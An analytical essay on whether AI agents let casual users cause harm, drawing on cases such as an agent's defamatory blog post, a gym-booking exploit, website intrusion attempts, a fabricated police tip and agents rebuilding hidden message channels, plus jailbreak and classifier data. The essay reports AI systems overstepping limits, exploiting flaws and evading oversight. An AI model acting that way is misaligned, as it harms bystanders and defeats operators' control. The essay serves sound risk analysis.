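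Shambaugh refused for ordinary reasons. Matplotlib requires human involvement in new code, to limit the work for its volunteers, and this task was meant to teach beginners. He had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the post, about 1,100 words long, as an attempt to damage Shambaugh's reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The post contained obvious factual errors but was well written, and about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. These comments came mostly from people who had followed a link straight to the agent's blog. He doesn't call them foolish, because checking every claim takes far more work than making one up. The news site Ars Technica then published an article with quotations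 from him that an AI had made up, and withdrew it. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body that later contacted him, wrote that he had come forward "at tremendous cost to his privacy".

The operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI models as agents, inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They told the agent to schedule its own reminders to look for projects, change code and answer comments. They also told it to keep a blog so that they could read about its work there instead of getting messages.

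After that the operator did very little. Typical messages were "what code did you fix?" and "any blog updates?". The operator described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". This told the agent to stop bringing the operator the kind of decision that might have prevented the attack.

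The agent's character came from a plain-English file called SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" with strong opinions, and instructed it not to stand down or let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. It also instructed the agent to be funny, swear when appropriate and support free speech. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file read, "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

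Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to jailbreak a model, and no instruction to harm anyone. The operator may not have written all of it. OpenClaw's standard file already includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, and an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is. The operator said they didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" first appeared.

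Shambaugh worked out a timeline from the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in and continued for another 51 hours, posting an apology during that time. The operator says their only response to the complaints was "you should act more professional".

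The agent kept running for six days after the attack and continued to offer code to other projects. The operator never explained why. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it once the story spread. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

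### Who was responsible

Shambaugh put odds on three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack by itself | 75% | Activity through the night; long posts written too fast for a person; an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose story nobody can check, and who could have sent instructions at any time |
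| A person wrote it while pretending to be an agent | 5% | Many supposed agents on Moltbook, a social network for them, were really people |

The 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative file without considering the likely result and the possibility that the agent made the file more combative by editing it. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between the two.

His timeline is strong evidence against the third explanation, since few people could work at regular intervals for 59 hours. It is much weaker evidence against the second, because although software was clearly doing the work, an operator could still have typed one angry sentence in the eighth hour, and nobody outside has the logs to show it. One reader who commented on Shambaugh's written account thought the attack differed so much in tone from the agent's other posts that a person playing a role must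 have been involved. Shambaugh's odds of three to one seem reasonable, but they are the judgement of one person, who was also the victim.

Whether the operator ordered the attack matters a good deal for safeguards. If the operator did, a model could have refused the harmful instruction. If not, a safeguard that looked only at the operator's messages would have found nothing worse than rudeness and neglect. Shambaugh argues that the answer hardly matters to the rest of us, because personal attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way, and for a victim that is true.

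Nothing in the record suggests that the operator acted on impulse or was unskilled. They set up an isolated machine, used several suppliers and maintained the project for days, which makes them a careless experimenter. The case is good evidence that an agent can keep working with almost no attention from its operator, and fairly good evidence that it can harm someone without anyone intending it. It offers no direct evidence about angry people, although an angry person could write a far nastier file in five minutes and leave the agent running unattended.

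### Vague and joking goals

The operator described the agent's job as finding bugs in scientific software, fixing them and submitting the fixes. This description didn't cover what to do if a volunteer rejected a fix. A human assistant would draw on a lifetime's knowledge of what people usually tolerate. The agent had what its models had learned in training and a file containing an instruction not to stand down.

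People have given agents much stranger goals for fun. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT with Auto-GPT, an early open-source program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop. Its goals included destroying humanity, causing chaos and attaining immortality. The user also let it run without asking for approval before each step. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapon, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961, and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to recruit another AI model, which declined to help.

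Nobody was hurt, because ChaosGPT could do little except search, write files and post messages. The episode is nearly useless as a forecast of what agents would do in 2026, but it clearly shows how the work was divided between person and software. The person supplied a silly ambition in a few words, and the software turned it into a list of tasks and started on them, as it would have done whether or not the person meant it.

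A present-day model would probably refuse a request to destroy humanity, but a request such as "see what you can find on this guy" or "get my old school to notice me" gives it less information to judge by. The user may have a prank in mind, or nothing definite, and the agent has to choose the method and decide how far to go. Users who leave the planning to an agent may find out what they were willing to do only after it has acted, whereas they would have found out along the way if they had made the plan themselves.

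### Ordinary requests that went too far

In 2026 agents also broke rules while carrying out benign requests. An Australian technology professional asked his assistant, which used Claude through OpenClaw, to book a gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved places well before the system was supposed to allow it. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber-security response team, reported that it booked weeks ahead, while Axios reported months.

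*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) describes a user who was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether an AI agent could move him to the top. It reproduces the agent's reply, which said that the system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent had tested this on the person in first place and reported that "it actually went through". The user moved up to third, but the agent couldn't restore the other person's place.

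The user had asked a question, and the agent answered it by experimenting on someone else's booking. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), cites the incident as an example of the risk of specification gaming, in which an agent takes a shortcut that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with what the user intended. People acting on impulse seldom write careful instructions, and the agency says that ambiguous instructions, like poorly enforced limits, make unsafe actions more likely.

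Agents run by OpenAI tried to break into websites in May and June 2026 while collecting data. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes findings by Transluce, a research lab that studies AI oversight. The targets were an Australian public health site, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a public statistics site. The agents used standard hacking techniques, such as sending database commands through an input field. They sent few such probes, and Transluce found no evidence that any worked.

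In an earlier case, from March, an agent escalated during a dull task. It was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics and first requested them directly. When that failed, it tried a service that converts web pages into text, and when that failed too, it packed a small program into a web address. A person who was only curious about the figures would probably have given up after the first attempt.

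The third example is a false report to the police. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, was running in an automated test in which it made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

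The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The model found an action that even this carefully considered list didn't cover, and a teenager who types one sentence to an agent won't write any list of restrictions.

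Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or obtained data that required a fee or an access token. The company says the cases it has found had minimal effects. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In the earlier model's terms, the agent's own q is too high. Its operator might have given up because of the restriction.

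All of this is evidence that such behaviour happens, but not of how often. Companies haven't published how many ordinary tasks agents complete without incident, and the number must be enormous. In September 2026 Anthropic judged the misbehaviour in a separate set of hacking tests unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. The gym case makes it hard to apply that judgement to every kind of rule-breaking, though cancelling a stranger's booking is much milder than what happened in those tests.

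### When nobody is watching

Even a small chance of going too far on each action adds up over a long run. Suppose an agent takes one action a minute, and on average one in every 1,000 is something its operator would have forbidden (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one forbidden action is about 2% in a 20-minute session and about 97% in 59 hours. If the operator has lost interest and stopped watching, no one is there to stop the agent after the first forbidden action, and it can go on to a second and third.

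The gym user learned what had happened because he read the agent's message. If he had asked his question and then forgotten about the class, the stranger would still have lost their place and nobody would have known why. He also worked in technology, so he could understand a remark about missing authorisation checks. A novice might have noticed only that he was now third on the list. An operator can therefore miss the danger by not checking what the agent did or by not understanding it, and one who is both inattentive and unskilled may do either.

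Professionals miss things as well. The Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for 72 days, until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police heard about it nine days later. A filter had marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it, but neither Anthropic nor the police had set up the filter to catch tips like this one.

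During a hacking test at OpenAI, agents left messages for one another on the company's own systems. According to Axios, researchers who were fixing a server outage erased these messages unknowingly. The agents needed no more than two days to set up a new channel, and they later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents were doing hacking exercises, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary errands. But the researchers were experts working on their own machines, and even they didn't realise they had interrupted the agents. A bored operator who types "stop that" and closes the window may have no better idea of whether the agent stopped.

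An inattentive operator will also find it hard to judge how far the damage will spread. The people who attacked Dyn chose their target themselves and still did far more damage than they intended. An agent may choose both the target and the method, so its operator may know even less about the likely damage.

ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially when it deals with other people or outside services. This restores some of the lost steps, but clicking "yes" takes far less effort than getting a hacking tool to work. If an agent asks for approval eight times and impulsive people continue past each request with probability 0.98, the share who finish falls only from 49% to about 42%. To lower it much further, the requests would have to make people stop and think. MJ Rathbun's operator found even occasional questions too much trouble and stopped them with a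 five-word instruction.

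## Whether casual misuse could cause a catastrophe

One man died in Wichita after a quarrel over a $1.50 wager, and the attack on Dyn cost Sony about $2.7 million. A catastrophe would be thousands of times worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), sets the threshold at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is writing about the risks of his own product, worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) about attacks that kill millions. Neither man is mainly concerned with bored teenagers, but both arguments depend on how many people could do enormous harm, and agents may add many casual users to that number.

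### Ability and motive

The argument has four steps:

1. Very few people want to kill or ruin large numbers of others.
2. Very few people are able to.
3. Hardly anyone has belonged to both groups.
4. A tool that gives everyone the ability leaves only the rarity of the motive to protect us.

Suppose one adult in a million has the motive and one in 100,000 has the ability (both figures are invented). Among a billion adults, 1,000 would have the motive and 10,000 would have the ability. If motive and ability were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.01. That number would rise to 1,000 if everyone had the ability. It would still be 10 if only one adult in 100 did.

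Amodei suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated, which would make the starting number even lower. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character and a career to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years as the Unabomber. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, but it tried and failed to make biological weapons.

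Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against a negative correlation. Amodei replies that when an attack is hard to carry out, only able people will succeed. His logic is sound, but it also means that past attacks can't show how many unskilled people would have attacked if they could. He predicts that a substantial number would, as happens with crimes that need little ability, such as school shootings.

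Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He expects that people would destroy many cities, some out of nihilism or revenge, some for extortion, and some only to "see what would happen". He finds similar motives, including curiosity, among malicious hackers today, though he thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack.

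Curiosity can be a casual motive, so the argument extends to impulsive people, but only if the weapon is quick to make. Bostrom contrasts a bomb that anyone could build at the kitchen sink in an afternoon with one that takes five people a year. He adds that the slower weapon could still threaten civilisation if a single use could kill billions. That threat would come from a patient group, because impulsive people won't spend a year on such a project, however destructive the result.

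On the other hand, more people probably feel such a wish briefly than hold it all year. If one adult in 10,000 wanted to do something terrible on one day each year (another invented figure), that would be 100,000 people in a billion, or about 274 on any given day. All of them could have time to make a weapon that took an afternoon, but nearly all would lose the wish before finishing one that took months. Bostrom leaves open whether any technology as dangerous as his imaginary bomb exists.

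### When the least cautious person decides

People can cause a disaster without meaning any harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom could take some action alone. Each person acts if they think the action would do good. The action therefore happens whenever the most optimistic person favors it, so the group takes harmful actions too often.

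In their model, each estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so that acting would be a mistake, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four, 58% in a group of five and 97% in a group of 20.

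One historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Austin resembles the careless experimenter, who sincerely thinks that an agent's errand is harmless. The model fits an angry person less well, because he may want the damage rather than just underestimate it. The remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose doesn't suit him either, because it requires him to stop and think first. They advise people who could act alone to consult the others, defer to laws or a vote, or at least imagine how a vote would go.

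They also concede that their principle might have silenced people such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, and that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession and argues that acting alone has mostly done good. This is a serious objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is less reassuring about people who use agents on a whim, because Ellsberg and the other dissidents it cites had considered what they were doing.

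### The chance of at least one success

The same mathematics applies to people who mean harm. Let p be the chance that one person causes a catastrophe in a given year, and n the number of people with access to the necessary tool. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

Chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| People with access (n) | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 100 million |
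|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 63% |

If each of a million people independently has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1% a year, or nearly 10% over a decade. If each person's chance is a hundred times higher, the annual risk is about 63%.

Both numbers are hard to estimate. As with expected harm, n counts only people who have the dangerous tool, in this case a model that can do this particular harm and that they can get to help. n may jump whenever somebody releases an open-weight model or finds a new jailbreak. p combines the chances that a person wants to do it, starts, finishes and succeeds, and nobody has measured any of these for catastrophic harm.

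A record with no catastrophes is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3 ÷ n. Suppose ten million people had used capable agents for a year without a catastrophe. The true yearly probability per user, p, could still be anywhere from zero to about 3 in 10 million. At that upper limit, 100 million users would cause about 30 catastrophes a year.

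People don't act independently either. Amodei points out that mass murderers copy one another, with serial killings common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings more common later. Such copying makes quiet years more frequent and bad years worse, as does many attackers' use of the same agent.

The formula also uses one p for everyone, although a few people may account for most of the danger. Suppose 1,000 committed people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and 100 million casual users each have a 1 in 10 billion chance. The committed group would cause an expected 0.1 catastrophes a year and the casual group 0.01. Casual users can therefore far outnumber committed people without being the main threat. Whether they could be the main threat depends on how a catastrophe would come about.

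### One act that spreads by itself

Harm that spreads by itself requires the least persistence from whoever starts it. Austin's rabbits spread without further effort from him, and Mirai found new cameras without its owner's help.

Suppose every infected computer infects two more. The twentieth round alone will contain about a million machines (2²⁰). If each infects only 0.9 others on average, the outbreak will end after about ten machines in total. The person responsible may have done the same thing in both cases. The size of the outbreak depends on how many machines are vulnerable and how quickly their owners fix them, which a casual actor is unlikely to know.

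Software companies can often send a fix to millions of machines within days. Amodei considers biology much harder to defend, because a disease spreads without help, while detection, vaccination and treatment all need coordination across large populations. However, a casual actor might get malware that spreads from an agent or published code, whereas a biological attack would still require laboratory work.

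### Many small acts at once

Bostrom also considers disasters that no single person could cause, like a much worse version of global warming in which each driver does a little damage and the total is ruinous. He thinks these disasters require incentives that appeal to a great many people, such as money, status or convenience. Boredom is a weaker incentive, but a prank that takes one sentence to type might not need a strong one.

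Small acts overwhelm a shared service only if many happen at once. Suppose a million people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of making a false emergency call, and their region's dispatchers can handle 20 such calls a day. They would receive about 1,000 false calls a year, or fewer than three a day on average, and random variation would practically never push a day's total above 20. If a video persuaded those 1,000 callers to act on the same evening, the service would be overwhelmed. The danger comes from anything that makes people act at the same time, such as a craze, a grievance or news of a software flaw that anyone can exploit.

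PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, provided a test in October 2026. Its developers released emergency fixes on October 21 for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says that word leaked early and that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

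Mass exploitation had not followed by October 26. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports successful attacks only on decoy servers, which a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Working attacks therefore existed, targets were widespread, and the news had reached everyone at the same time. This was a good opportunity for casual users to attack whatever an agent could break into, if large numbers of them were ready to do so.

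Several things could explain why they didn't. Website owners may have installed the fixes quickly, hosted models may have refused to help, or few people may have been interested. Five days is also a short time. BabidiGhost was still finding servers in November with a flaw that had been on the US government's list since August. The case is decent evidence that a crowd of attackers doesn't form within days, but weak evidence about the following months. It also showed that fear of an attack can restrict access to major websites before any mass attack happens.

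### One person who sets out to kill

Amodei worries more about biological weapons than about any other way one person could use AI to kill on a large scale, though he thinks the use of AI to seize power probably deserves more concern. He fears that a model could guide an unskilled person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that, even with an AI's help, the work might demand "an amount of patience that most disturbed individuals simply don't have". Such people might also find these weapons unappealing, because the weapons could infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people and don't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. If someone had a 70% chance of carrying on each week, their chance of still being at work after six months would be about 1 in 10,000.

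He replies that this protection is flimsy. Motives can change, ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers put in a lot of time and effort, and even an extremely rare motive has to occur only once. He wouldn't expect an attack as soon as many people could carry one out, but he sees a serious risk of one among millions of people over several years.

This is a good reason to worry about unskilled people who are patient, but it barely answers the objection about impulsive people, because the September 11 hijackers were not impulsive. An impulsive person becomes a plausible mass killer only if the months of work shrink to about an afternoon, or if he keeps returning to the same idea, in which case he is no longer acting on impulse.

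### What novices achieved in the laboratory

Physical work may also stop people who have patience but not practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with their safety filters off.

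AI made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly, and for nearly every intermediate stage, more people reached it with AI than without. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

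So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is better evidence against a very large effect. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling" the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The pooled estimate's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling.

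*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 experts and skilled forecasters taken before the trial's results came out. On average, they forecast that 12% of participants would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. In a commentary published by the evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's senior researchers reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the results. The researcher also warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in practice, since many participants are slow to learn how to use it.

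AI helped novices far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Answers with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, as in the hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied.

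These results suggest that models from 2025 gave novices a lot of knowledge but only a little practical ability. Inexperience wasn't the only problem, though, because Rodriguez and colleagues found wrong advice in the laboratory trial's transcripts. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial is a shaky guide to what a patient novice could do with a model from late 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warn biosecurity professionals against relying on people's inexperience in the laboratory as a safeguard.

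We can't learn much about impulsive novices from this study. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and paid participants by the hour with a bonus for finishing. Even so, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. Someone acting in anger would have no such laboratory, wages or scheduled sessions.

Automation could eventually remove some of the physical work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still built and stocked it and dealt with some breakdowns, and Turner notes that the work doesn't establish that novices could do anything dangerous there. A casual user would also need access to such a laboratory, and its owners could check and refuse requests, as could a company that hosts an agent.

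### Defenders with the same tools

AI also helps defenders. In the PHP case, researchers used AI to find the flaws and reported them in time for the developers to release fixes. Amodei thinks cyber defence has some hope of keeping up with attacks if people invest in it. He expects less of defence in biology, where he puts more weight on preventing models from helping attackers. He also supports mandatory screening of synthetic gene orders, which US federal law did not require when he wrote.

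Good defence should work particularly well against casual attackers, who tend to rely on known weaknesses and move on when they fail. But a fix helps only after the defender installs it, and the insurer that BabidiGhost robbed had not done so. AI may therefore widen the gap between organisations that maintain their systems and those that don't, including many of the schools and small firms that casual attackers are likely to choose.

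Another response is to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass harm. The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes deradicalisation in reply to Bostrom, who has more confidence in policing and global governance. Deradicalisation might work on committed extremists, but it would do little to stop someone who has no ideology and is acting on a passing impulse.

### Novices in company safety frameworks

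AI companies already plan for unskilled attackers. Their safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and several define these by the kind of person the model could help:

| Framework | Whom the model would help |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
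| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources |

The first two thresholds concern biological, chemical and similar weapons, as does Google DeepMind's reference to low-resource actors. Anthropic has acted on its threshold by releasing Claude Opus 4 and several later models with extra protections, including a separate system (a classifier) that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons.

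Unlike a bored 14-year-old, these "novices" have some technical education. The definitions describe their skill or resources but not how long they would keep trying. Half the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were studying or had studied a biological science. Amodei explains that Anthropic's classifiers mainly guard against detailed help that extends over weeks or months. This is sensible in biology because a quick attack by an untrained person is very unlikely.

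It makes less sense for computers, where RAND's agent finished each exercise within an hour. A threshold based on skill treats a model that needs 200 careful instructions the same as one that needs a single careless instruction, provided a novice could succeed with either. For an impulsive user, that difference may determine whether the attack happens. Thresholds for severe harm by one attacker can also miss a model that lets a million people each do minor damage. To account for impulsive users, companies would have to measure how much time, money and attention a harmful task requires from the user, as well as whether a novice can complete it.

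## Refusals, monitoring and account controls against casual users

Companies that host AI models can check who signs up, train models to refuse, block requests, make an agent ask before it acts, limit its budget, keep records, close accounts and call the police. An obstacle that only delays an expert adversary may stop someone acting on a dare. The image generator of X's chatbot Grok shows what casual users did when a company omitted nearly all of these controls.

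### Grok with almost nothing in the way

In late December 2025, anyone on X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it, and many people asked it to show women in bikinis or wearing even less. The request took one sentence and was free, and everyone could see the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. It estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times's more cautious estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days.

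Both figures count images rather than people, and a few enthusiasts may have made thousands each. The campaign group didn't look at the requests, so its total may include images of fictional people and consenting adults. But even the lower figure is very large for something hardly anyone could do a few years earlier.

On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in replies, although the separate Grok app stayed free. The following week, X announced that it would stop all users from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes. According to Reuters, the number of sexualised images appearing publicly on X then fell. But nine Reuters reporters who tested Grok on photographs of themselves and each other still got sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January, and for 29 of 43 later in the month.

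The surge therefore ended while Grok was still granting most such requests. The fee and the loss of an audience probably put many people off, but governments were also threatening X by then and interest may have been fading anyway, so the decline can't be attributed to the restrictions alone. It would also be wrong to expect the same users to produce three million break-ins, because altering a photograph worked nearly every time and many of them probably thought of it as a joke.

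### Sign-up, age and identity

Opening an ordinary chatbot account takes a few minutes, and many casual users already have one for homework or office work. A paid plan also requires a payment card, which stops some children. Age checks may catch a bored 14-year-old, but they don't screen out adults who act in anger.

Proof of identity is a bigger obstacle because users must give their names before they do anything. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify themselves before using its latest models through its API. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected this to mean a government photo ID and a limit of one organisation per developer. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check covers the organisation, not each person who uses its account.

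A pupil who guesses a teacher's password would get past an identity check. An expert can routinely buy or steal an account. The man who broke into 14 companies ran his agent on a web developer's stolen account, so an identity check would have identified the developer instead of him.

### What models refuse

A refusal delays a casual user by a few seconds and may discourage him. Refusal rates depend on the model. In 2024 the AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan published AgentHarm, a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks for agents, with plainly worded instructions. Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the tasks, GPT-4o about half, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85%.

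The most detailed figures from 2026 are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In a coding test, Anthropic gave each version 61 malicious requests, ten times each, for things like malware, denial-of-service code and software for secretly monitoring someone. Another 61 requests were for legitimate security work. A computer-use test had 112 tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse.

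| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Malicious computer-use tasks refused | Legitimate security requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 85.7% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 93.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 84.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 85.7% | 99.0% |

Mythos 5.1's computer-use score is equivalent to refusing 96 of the 112 tasks. The other 16 aren't a success rate for attackers, because an agent that doesn't refuse may still fail or do only a harmless part of the job. Anthropic also ran both tests without the extra safeguards used with the public model.

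Refusal rates haven't risen steadily with newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model had the highest rate of helping with legitimate security tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious ones among the models compared. Anthropic had found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. A penetration tester and an intruder may type the same sentence, so a company often can't reduce one kind of error without accepting more of the other. Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check, the kind of claim that worked for the 14-company attacker.

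An average refusal rate of about 90% can protect against casual users much better than against determined ones. Suppose a model fails to refuse 9.7% of the time, independently on each try. A casual user who has a 50% chance of trying again after each refusal would eventually get through about 18% of the time. A determined user with a 98% chance of trying again would get through about 84% of the time. The tries may not be independent, though, because the model might always refuse some requests and never refuse others. Persistence would then help much less, and a casual user who happened to make a request the model never refuses would succeed on the first try.

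The AI Security Institute tests safeguards against experts by measuring how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. In December 2025 it compared two models released six months apart. For biological misuse, the specialists needed about 10 minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and protection against other kinds of misuse was often weaker.

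Seven hours is one day's work for a professional, but hardly anyone acting on a whim would spend that long, even if they had the skill. They don't need to if someone else publishes the result, as Jha did with Mirai. For casual users, the measure therefore matters mainly in combination with how fast companies disable published jailbreaks. Complaints on criminal forums suggest that by late 2024 this often took only days.

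### Blocking requests as they arrive

Besides training the model itself, companies use classifiers to check conversations and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic divides computer-security requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, defacing websites, spyware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, breaking passwords, writing attack code | Block for the general public |
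| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, setting up firewalls, education | Allow |

The prohibited group includes much of what a casual attacker would want from an agent, such as knocking a rival gamer offline or spying on an ex-partner. These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that don't involve malware, cheating in games, or automated purchases, though other classifiers cover some of these. A system built to stop hacking may therefore not detect an angry user's request for a thousand abusive messages or a convincing false accusation.

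In Anthropic's own test, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught practically every harmful example. Outside testers also had little success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on tasks involving known software flaws, and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, testers did get a complete working attack, but each time a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps and the testers did a lot of manual work. Gray Swan's automated attacker extracted useful information for only 2 of 200 questions. These are high barriers for a beginner, although Anthropic paid for at least some of the outside testing, and 74 hours is short compared with the time thousands of users can spend trying.

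The classifiers have failed before. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks it in more than 99% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

When safeguards block a request to Fable in Anthropic's apps, an older model can answer instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. According to Anthropic, if the older model's safeguards also block the request, the user can edit the message and retry. The replacement for Fable 5.1 is Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was one of the two models with which RAND's agent solved every hacking exercise, so Opus 4.8 is probably capable enough for a casual user whose request gets past its safeguards.

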